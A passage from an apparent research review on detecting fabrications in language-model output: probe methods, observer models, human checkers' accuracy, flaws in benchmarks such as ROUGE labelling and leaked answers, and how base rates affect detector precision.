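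When fabrication rates differ between tasks, a detector can get a high overall score just by identifying the task. For example, if one task has 90 fabrications in 100 responses and another has 20 in 100, a detector that flags every response from the first and none from the second has an overall AUROC of 0.85, although it can't tell fabricated responses from the others within either task.

Dubanowska and colleagues built a detector that flags every data-to-text response. On Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.71, the same as the semantic entropy probe. SAPLMA had 0.70, and ReDeEP, a leading attention-based method, had 0.73 to 0.75. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64. A linear probe could also identify the data-to-text task from the hidden states without error, so a detector can easily learn this shortcut.

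Detectors trained on RAGTruth did poorly when tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51, and SAPLMA had 0.55. Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task did almost as poorly when tested on another.

Set beside the other experiments, this looks like a frequent failure but not an inevitable one:

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
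| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.51 |
| Lee and colleagues | Supplied answers | The model's own answers | 0.48 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long factual answers and trivia | Long medical answers | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long factual answers and trivia | Mathematics problems | 0.86 |

The variety of the training data probably explains much of the difference. Obeso and colleagues used prompts from many fields, and each answer mixed true and false details, so a probe couldn't find the errors from the subject alone. They also found that probes transferred better from long answers to trivia than from trivia to long answers. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers.

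The medical result has a weakness: Claude labelled both the training and the test answers, so a probe could learn some of Claude's mistakes. The mathematics result is less open to this objection because those problems have known answers.

Lee and colleagues interpret failed transfer more optimistically. The mean shifts in their three datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. They suggest that different kinds of fabrication leave different traces, and that a modest number of labelled examples from the new setting is enough to retrain a probe. If they are right, a hospital could use the same method with its own labelled answers.

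### Reading the states of a second model

A user of a closed model can't see its hidden states. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead give the finished text to a second, open model, which they call the observer, and read the observer's hidden states.

The observer processes the supplied documents, the question and the response without generating any text. The software averages the hidden states from a middle layer over the tokens of the response. It then reduces the average to 512 numbers, which keeps the probe from memorising its training data, and applies logistic regression. Without any safeguard against memorisation, the probe for the largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on new responses.

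The task is to decide whether the documents support the response, so this is a test of faithfulness and not of truth. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested on 2,700 others, written by six models including GPT-4. Pooled over all of them, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer whether anything is unsupported | 0.42–0.73 |
| MiniCheck | 0.66 |
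| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words | 0.86 |
| Grounding probe, four observers | 0.88–0.89 |
| Best grounding probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.92 |

The first row uses the same four observers as the grounding probes, so their hidden states evidently contain information that is missing from their answers when prompted. However, Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap. Observer size made little difference to the score. The smallest observer, with 3 billion parameters, reached 0.879 and took 60 milliseconds per response, while the largest, with 14 billion, reached 0.894 and took 198 milliseconds.

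These are pooled figures on the dataset that Dubanowska and colleagues criticised, so some of the score comes from differences between tasks. But the probe relies less on those differences than ReDeEP did. With the largest observer, its AUROC was 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 on questions and 0.84 on summaries. On GPT-4's responses alone, it was 0.81, or 0.87 when the probe was combined with LettuceDetect.

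For closed models, a probe mainly needs to work on responses from a model that was absent from its training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues left out each of the six models in turn, the AUROC changed by about 0.02 at most. All six models date from 2023, though, and newer ones may make subtler errors.

Rathmayr and colleagues add the more basic caveat that the training and test data follow the same annotation convention. Annotators have to decide, for instance, whether a reasonable inference from a document counts as unsupported. A probe could learn these annotators' habits and score well on their test labels without measuring support in any wider sense.

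Without further training, the probes had an AUROC on a different dataset, HaluEval, of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The dialogue scores may be lower because RAGTruth contains no dialogue. But it does contain summaries, so even a familiar task can become much harder when the source of the data changes.

Rathmayr and colleagues know of no earlier work that probes a separate model in this way, but Obeso and colleagues had already used one model's probe on text from other models. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUROC on its own model's text. That experiment tested facts about the world, with no documents supplied. Larger detectors did better, as did detectors checking smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small detector lacks the knowledge to confirm some of what a larger model gets right.

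A small open model used as an observer is therefore more promising for checking a closed model's summaries than its unsourced claims. When it checks a summary, its input includes the source document. Its hidden states for an unsourced claim reflect its own knowledge, and the strongest closed models are likely to state many facts that it has never learned.

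## How well people find fabrications

A person with a browser can check facts that a small observer model has never learned. Researchers also use people's verdicts to train and score many automatic detectors. People's accuracy therefore affects both how well manual checking can work and how reliable the labels behind automatic detectors are.

### Checking a claim by hand

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, give a detailed account of manual checking. They had PhD students check long research reports that AI agents had written in the students' own fields. The work went roughly like this:

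1. Choose the claims to check. A report can contain hundreds, and a hard one can take hours. The researchers therefore picked about 40 sentences per report, favouring important claims and ones that seemed likely to be wrong.
2. Go to the source. The citation is the place to start, but it may be outdated or one-sided, and some claims have no citation, so the checker also searches the wider literature.
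3. Read whether the source supports the claim. Every part of the sentence needs support, so one false date makes the whole sentence wrong.
4. Record the verdict and the reason. The students chose between supported, contradictory and inconclusive. A written reason lets somebody else challenge the verdict later.

Written rules help annotators mark errors consistently. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators of mathematical solutions mark each error as a separate stretch of text, even if it is logically related to another, and write "No errors!" if they find none.

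Checking 944 claims for *DeepFact* took more than 400 hours, including repeat checks, and the outside experts earned about $30 an hour. That is 25 minutes and $13 per claim, or slightly more. Min and colleagues spent $4 per biography, or only 10 to 15 cents per claim, because their annotators compared simple facts with Wikipedia.

### What ordinary readers catch

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the US to rate the accuracy of 18 answers each on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, of which a third were correct, a third contained a subtle fabrication and a third contained a blatant one. For example, where the correct answer was "white", the subtle fabrication was "pale violet hue" and the blatant one was "a brilliant shade of neon green".

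The 207 readers who saw no warning rated only 25% of the subtle fabrications and 48% of the blatant ones as inaccurate. Random ratings would have marked 40% as inaccurate. However, "unsure" counted as a miss, so these readers didn't necessarily believe the other 75% of the subtle fabrications. Participants also spent about 43 seconds on each answer, and the task didn't require them to look anything up.

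In a follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write the answers. Unaided readers rated the accuracy of the subtle fabrications at 3.66 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the first experiment. Stronger models may write more believable fabrications, though the prompts also changed.

How many fabrications people catch depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 40 volunteers up to 15 seconds to find the wrong word in an AI-written description of a picture. Five people judged each description. In one example, all of them noticed that the sky wasn't "cloudless", but only one in five noticed that a boat wasn't made of wood. The median response time for the boat was 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted the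 description without looking closely.

Pang and colleagues called 351 of the errors obvious, mostly because at least four of the five people found them, and 219 elusive, mostly because no more than two did. They left out the errors in between, so these counts don't give an overall detection rate.

### What experts catch

Doctors also do poorly when they review drafts quickly. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each one adequately. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply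 that contained an error. These figures may not apply exactly to fabrications, because they also cover omissions.

Careful checking can also use up the time a draft saves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations that found AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

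The PhD students in *DeepFact* had much more time and had chosen the reports they felt most confident about. Their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which gave them a reason to be careful. The tests were 143 claims with known answers, and the researchers had planted an error in 120 of them, such as a misattributed citation or a reversal of cause and effect. The students judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly, while calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. They must therefore have missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

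Peer reviewers and editors, who don't usually check every reference, also left in most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues tracked.

Specialists also disagree with one another. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experienced fact-checkers judged about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.39 for these judgments, compared with 0.83 when experts classified the types of sources that AI answers cited.

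Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to judge a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers can find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they are enough to support "most states".

High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second annotators from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first. For instance, a researcher who trained models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, although both subjects belong to language model research.

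### Fluent text and reliance on advice

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations. Of these, 58% described poor content quality as the main sign. A fabrication as well written as the text around it does not show this sign.

*New sources of inaccuracy?* suggests that a fluent, authoritative style encourages people to read less critically, because they prefer information that is easy to process. This is plausible, but the essay calls for experiments to test it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested the effect of fluent text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, and warns that this leads people to rely on wrong answers.

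The evidence is better for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

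| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

Supporters of detection could cite this only as indirect evidence that people will check less as models improve, in line with the accuracy paradox described by Li and colleagues. The ten correct suggestions resemble a system that people have learned to trust. But the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice and did not vary how reliable the adviser was, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A direct test would give different groups advice with different error rates. Until someone runs one with chatbots, the claim that rarer errors are harder for people to catch remains plausible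 but unproven.

### Warnings, highlights and search results

Half of the readers in *Fakes of Varying Shades* saw a warning that answers might contain inaccurate information. They caught 32% of the subtle fabrications and 57% of the blatant ones, compared with 25% and 48% for readers who saw no warning. The warning didn't make readers more suspicious of correct answers, which they rated 4.00 on average with the warning and 3.98 without it. But readers who saw it still missed most of the subtle fabrications, and they were no less likely to share false answers.

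Search results had a larger effect. In *Catch Me if You Search*, 560 people rated nine answers each. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran a search themselves. These are the average accuracy ratings out of 5:

| Answer | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
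| Blatant fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The gap in ratings between correct answers and subtle fabrications about doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when people were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Only in the second case did people trust correct answers more. Subtle fabrications still scored above the midpoint of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, so people evidently don't always use the evidence they have.

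Both search groups also rated the chatbot lower overall, at about 3.3 compared with 3.55. A company that helps users find errors may therefore make its product less popular.

Highlighting doubtful passages has worked less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and to count the beans in photos of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Another group saw a reminder to verify the advice, and a third received advice that hinted at the answer without stating it.

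On the logic questions, highlighting made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice, and their overall judgement didn't significantly improve. Only the reminder clearly helped people tell good advice from bad on these questions, and no aid clearly helped on the jars. Bo and colleagues deliberately avoided factual questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about fabrication. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

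Colouring text by an estimate of its accuracy may work better than colouring it by token probability, which is a weak sign of error. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six such designs. Users trusted the model more with all of them, which is an improvement only if the text is accurate. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. The scores may have corrected both groups, but extreme first ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate something again.

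### People and judge models compared

Judge models now do better than individual experts on some difficult tasks. An agent based on GPT-4.1 judged about 73% of the hidden *DeepFact* claims correctly, compared with 61% for the students. When the students reviewed the agent's verdicts and reasons, their accuracy rose to 80%, and after two more rounds with stronger agents, it reached 91%.

In the first of these rounds, students who had been wrong accepted the agent's correct verdict 80% of the time, and students who had been right rejected its wrong verdict 83% of the time. Looking again doesn't by itself explain the improvement, because no student corrected a mistake when the agent was also wrong.

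The students did much better than the radiologists or the physicians. They had already reached their own verdicts, could compare two sets of reasons, and knew that either might be wrong. Bo and colleagues' participants also answered first, but they finished the study in about ten minutes and couldn't look up the answers. Time and evidence therefore probably matter more than answering first.

Judges that work without evidence are less useful. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on real conversations. The best one caught 72% of the hallucinations, and four caught no more than half.

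Human labels remain the standard for ambiguous claims, but one person's verdict is a poor standard. Wilde and colleagues had senior experts settle disagreements between fact-checkers, then compared an AI judge's verdicts with the final labels. The judge's published scores imply that it flagged about three quarters of the false claims and about a quarter of the true ones.

However, some of the judge's apparent false alarms were fair objections. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and other experts had called true. In 60% of cases, the judge was right or the claim had a real problem. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% combines clear errors with arguable ones, and the reviewers worked with the organisation that built the judge, so this result doesn't show that the judge was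 better than the experts.

Huang and colleagues' checking agent costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $0.21 if it checks ten related claims together, compared with about $13 for a human expert. It agreed with the final *DeepFact* labels on 83% of claims, or 76% when it checked them in groups of ten. These agreement rates may be somewhat too high, because versions of the same agent had proposed changes to the labels.

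For important documents, experts may be most useful for settling disputes between checkers. The *DeepFact* students had to examine 621 claims in the first round but only 182 in the last, because they reviewed only claims where the agent disagreed with the current verdict. This saves time but doesn't correct mistakes the checkers share. In the first round with an agent, the student and the agent were both wrong on 11% of the hidden claims.

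## Whether published detection scores can be trusted

A detector's AUROC depends on which answers it is tested on and which of those are labeled as fabricated. If the labels are wrong, or if fabricated answers differ from sound ones in some superficial way, a detector can score well without being very useful. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 re-tested well-known detectors with these problems in mind. They give good reason to think many published scores are too high, although two of them include conclusions that their data don't fully support.

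### Labels based on word overlap

Researchers who test a detector on thousands of questions need a fast way to label the answers. Many use ROUGE, a 2004 formula for grading summaries by the words they share with a reference text. The ROUGE-L version finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then combines the shares of the answer's words and the reference's words that belong to this series into an F1 score. An answer that scores below a threshold, typically 0.3, counts as fabricated.

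If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the model's six words matches. The word-overlap score is 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1), or 0.29, so the right answer counts as a fabrication. If the reference is that full sentence and the model writes "The capital of France is Lyon", five of six words match, and the wrong answer passes with a score of 0.83.

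Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE labels with human verdicts. Three people judged 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to real Google queries, and so did a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Agreement with the human verdicts was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge model, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

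| Labels from | Wrong answers flagged, of 70 | Right answers flagged, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 |
| Judge model | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE caught almost every error, but it also marked most of the correct answers as fabrications. The sample exaggerates the problem because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge model disagreed. Across all answers to three sets of questions, the judge model confirmed 73% of ROUGE's flags for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for Mistral.

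Janiak and colleagues then scored several detectors twice, once with each kind of label. These are the AUROCs on the Google queries:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's detection score on Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is calculated from the lower score, and the drop is about 31% of the higher one. It may be more informative to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

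The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. Perplexity's detection score barely changed on Llama's answers to the Google queries, and on trivia questions it rose from 0.733 to 0.789 with the judge's labels. EigenScore's detection score fell in every test. On SQuAD, it was about 0.64 with the judge's labels, compared with the 0.815 that Chen and colleagues reported for an older model. Different models and prompts may explain part of that gap.

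### Length as a detector

ROUGE penalises long answers, so a detector that responds to length can look good when ROUGE supplies the labels. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly. Janiak and colleagues also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers. This added no facts, but after four repetitions the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

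Length also has some real value for detecting wrong answers, because they tended to be longer than right ones even by the judge model's labels. The next table uses these labels and averages the AUROC over three sets of questions. The prompt for these results included five examples of short answers, which made the models' answers more uniform.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
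| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, the average length of the samples was a better detector than EigenScore or perplexity. Semantic entropy beat both measures of length on both models, though not by much. Its scores are fairly close to the 0.79 average that Farquhar and colleagues reported, so this re-test lowers the estimate for semantic entropy only slightly. Length would be a poor detector in practice because it would flag sound answers whenever a user asked for more detail.

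### Fabrications written to order

Some test sets contain fabrications that a model wrote on request. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a relevant passage and the right answer, and told it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. When the question was which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the right answer was "U.S. Highway 60" and the invented one was "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong versions for each example, then chose the more plausible one. The researchers produced 30,000 examples this way, covering questions, dialogue and summaries.

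*PARALLAX*, a May 2026 study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, examines what detectors learn from such data. It compares 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, using six datasets. It also tests four of the detectors on another 11 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using only two of the datasets.

In four of the datasets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, and sets of medical and legal questions), the prompt contained both the correct answer and the fabricated one. A detector that reads hidden states could therefore compare the two texts instead of finding signs that the model was unsure. To measure how much the wording alone reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares the words in the answers without running a language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on the medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

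The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which is based on how hidden states change between layers. The last two columns are for datasets that they describe as freely generated.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (control) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | n/a |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
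| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control's high score doesn't prove that the detectors used the same shortcut, because the control has the correct answer to compare with. Better evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. However, most of the 22 detectors scored near 0.5 on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt, so the leak inflated the scores of only a few methods.

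The leak comes from how a researcher formats the data, not from HaluEval itself. In their own test, Li, Cheng and colleagues showed a model one randomly chosen answer at a time. ChatGPT classified only 63% of the answers to questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Readers therefore need to know what was in the prompt before they trust or dismiss a HaluEval score.

Even when HaluEval's answers appear separately, a detector can score well by using shortcuts such as answer length. The instructions given to ChatGPT allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, a large difference when the right answer is a name. Janiak and colleagues found that HaluEval's fabricated answers tend to be longer.

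HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that human annotators checked, of which 19.5% contained fabrications. To find likely errors, the researchers sampled three replies to each of about 52,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 prompts whose replies differed most. This favours detectors that compare samples, because it selects for errors that vary from one sample to the next. Raw accuracy is also misleading, because a detector that labelled every reply sound would have been right 80.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 11 models that Li, Cheng and colleagues tested.

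### What HaluBench contains

Two supervised probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, and both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely written answers that an automatic judge labelled afterwards, so they treat these scores as their main evidence that some detectors work without shortcuts.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, who built HaluBench, describe it differently:

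| Source of examples | Number | Origin of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them on request |
| Four sets on finance, medicine and reading comprehension | 4,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models made real mistakes |

Only about 6% of the responses in HaluBench were written freely by a model. Two thirds of the dataset comes from HaluEval, which *PARALLAX* criticises most. The 500 HaluBench examples in *PARALLAX* may not have the same mix, but they probably include many answers that a model was prompted to get wrong.

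The labels seem reliable. Ravi and colleagues had experts check 200 examples from the four altered sets, and agreement was 94%. But an answer GPT-4o has altered may differ from a real mistake in ways a probe can learn. Two results suggest this happened. The text-only control scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the results table, although the paper's text puts it at about 0.50. The best probe also needed only 20 labelled examples to reach its full performance, which would be surprising if the task required a general sense of what is true.

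The score of 0.91 is therefore good evidence that a probe can separate correct answers from altered ones, but weak evidence that it can find a model's own mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a direction that separated supplied answers with an AUROC of 0.94 did no better than guessing on answers the model had written itself.

The low scores of some competing methods are hard to interpret for a related reason. INSIDE gives one score to the whole question, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when the model wrote neither. Its AUROC of 0.50 on such data is therefore little evidence of how well it works on the model's own answers.

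### Why results on RAGTruth conflict

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), whose responses come from six 2023 models, is closer to real use. Two annotators checked each of the 17,790 responses for unsupported content. They agreed on whether a response contained any in 91.8% of cases, and a third person reviewed large differences. Under the strict labeling rules, a true detail counts as a hallucination if the source omits it, and so does a claim that a restaurant has no wifi when the record leaves that field empty.

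According to the text of *PARALLAX*, all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which would mean that none worked. Its results table contradicts this. The table lists 0.78 for one of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods, which measures how much hidden states vary between samples, and 0.39 for another detector.

The experiment was also small, using 500 responses and keeping a fifth of them for testing. With about 31 fabricated and 69 sound responses in the test set, a detector that guessed at random would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 19 tests out of 20. Scores from 0.43 to 0.57 are therefore consistent with random guessing, but a weak detector could easily score in that range too.

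Other studies report much better results. The grounding probes of Rathmayr and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. In both studies, a model read responses that other models had written, since Llama 3.3 70B is not one of the six that produced RAGTruth. The difference is most likely due to the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 400, and DRIFT used more than 49,000 numbers per response. With so many numbers and so few examples, a probe can easily learn patterns that don't hold for new responses.

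The better results also have a weakness, because a detector could do well by recognising which model wrote a response. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that on RAGTruth's questions, the share of responses with a hallucination ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, a detector that used only the identity of the model that wrote a response would have an AUROC of 0.73 on the questions. One that used only the task would have 0.72 on GPT-4's responses, because GPT-4 made most of its errors when turning structured data into prose.

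The best single grounding probe scored 0.86 on questions and 0.81 on GPT-4's responses. Those scores are 0.13 and 0.09 higher than the shortcuts' scores, which is much less than their lead over 0.5. Neither score was measured with both the writer and the task held fixed, so how well the probe judges support is still uncertain.

Accuracy scores for judge models have a similar problem. GPT-4o correctly classified 84.3% of the 900 RAGTruth responses in HaluBench. Only 160 of those responses contain hallucinations, so a judge that passed every response would have scored 82.2%.

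Researchers still test detectors on RAGTruth, whose responses date from 2023. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) is one example. *LUMINA* (2025) also uses an extended test set with responses from Llama 3 8B, a newer but still small model.

### Whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination

Even with natural answers and careful labels, a score depends on what researchers count as a hallucination. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that a model that says "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe" has already warned the reader. A detector that flags such a reply adds nothing, yet many tests give it credit, including Janiak and colleagues' re-test, which counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination.

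Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-model papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 32 define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as output that is unfaithful to a source and 4 as output that contradicts itself. Only 25 even partly distinguish hallucination from uncertainty. Two detectors from this literature can therefore have the same AUROC but be good at detecting different things.

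Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors on hallucination papers before telling them about the hypotheses. All but one said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to reply, but that selection probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

The re-test ran 14 detection and mitigation methods on trivia questions and SimpleQA, using the two small models whose errors Kim and colleagues had sorted into recoverable and unrecoverable. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations from signs of uncertainty. The table gives the average hallucination score for these seven, from 0 to 1, and the share of errors they missed. "Invited" means that the sorting included the instruction that allows "I don't know".

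| Kind of error | Score, not invited | Missed, not invited | Score, invited | Missed, invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 0.54 | 34.2% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Recoverable | 0.43 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty, because that row has the highest scores. But the label applies to the question, not to the answer that the detector scored. A question gets the label if no variation produced the right answer and the model voiced doubt in at least one. The detectors saw only the original question, which the model may have answered confidently. In those cases, a high score is a success, because the detector found doubt that the model's answer didn't express. The experiment would need separate scores for answers that contain a warning to show how often detectors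 merely repeat it.

The 50.4% figure is also easy to misread, because the invitation changed how the researchers sorted the errors, while the detectors judged answers to the same original questions. When invited to decline, the model still asserts 4% of all the errors, and only these count as unrecoverable. Weighting each row by its share of the errors gives an overall miss rate of about 35% with or without the invitation.

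The seven methods' recall also varied widely on this small group, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some must have caught most of these errors and others very few. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a method that flags nearly everything would score well.

The methods that read hidden states caught more of the unrecoverable errors than of the recoverable ones, while those that rely on the model's stated confidence did worst on unrecoverable errors. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a probe can detect some errors that a model repeats every time. But each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group. Unrecoverable errors were even harder to correct than to detect. The uncertainty-based methods fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 2% to 4% of the unrecoverable ones, while methods that supplied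 outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the unrecoverable ones.

### How far this applies to the models of late 2026

The flaws in the labels and test sets don't depend on model size. ROUGE would also mark a long correct answer from Claude Fable 5.2 as a fabrication, and a detector would still score well on a dataset that mixes strong and weak writers by telling them apart.

The detection rates are much less likely to carry over. Janiak et al. and Kim et al. tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and none of the three studies ran its detectors on a leading closed model. Some methods may work better on larger models. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5 72B, although the HaluBench results show no clear trend with size.

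The errors that remain in a leading model may also be harder to detect, as Tan and colleagues' counts of stable errors suggest. The hardest group of errors in Kim and colleagues' study could make up a much larger share of the errors in a model that rarely guesses than in the two small models they tested.

Obeso and colleagues' detection results withstand these criticisms better than the others described so far. They tested their probes on long answers that the model had written itself, with labels that came from web searches instead of word matching. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden states seemed nearly useless in the RAGTruth test. Their results suggest that a probe can find real fabrications in a fairly large model's output when trained on enough of that model's own mistakes.

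## What a detector achieves at real error rates

Even a carefully measured AUROC doesn't show how often a flag is correct, because AUROC stays the same whether half of a chatbot's answers contain fabrications or only one in a thousand does.

### What a flag means

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 5% of which contain a fabrication, and a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. It catches 450 of the 500 fabrications, but it also flags 950 of the 9,500 sound answers. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags are right, or 32%. The same detector gives these results at other base rates:

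| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 998 | 2% |

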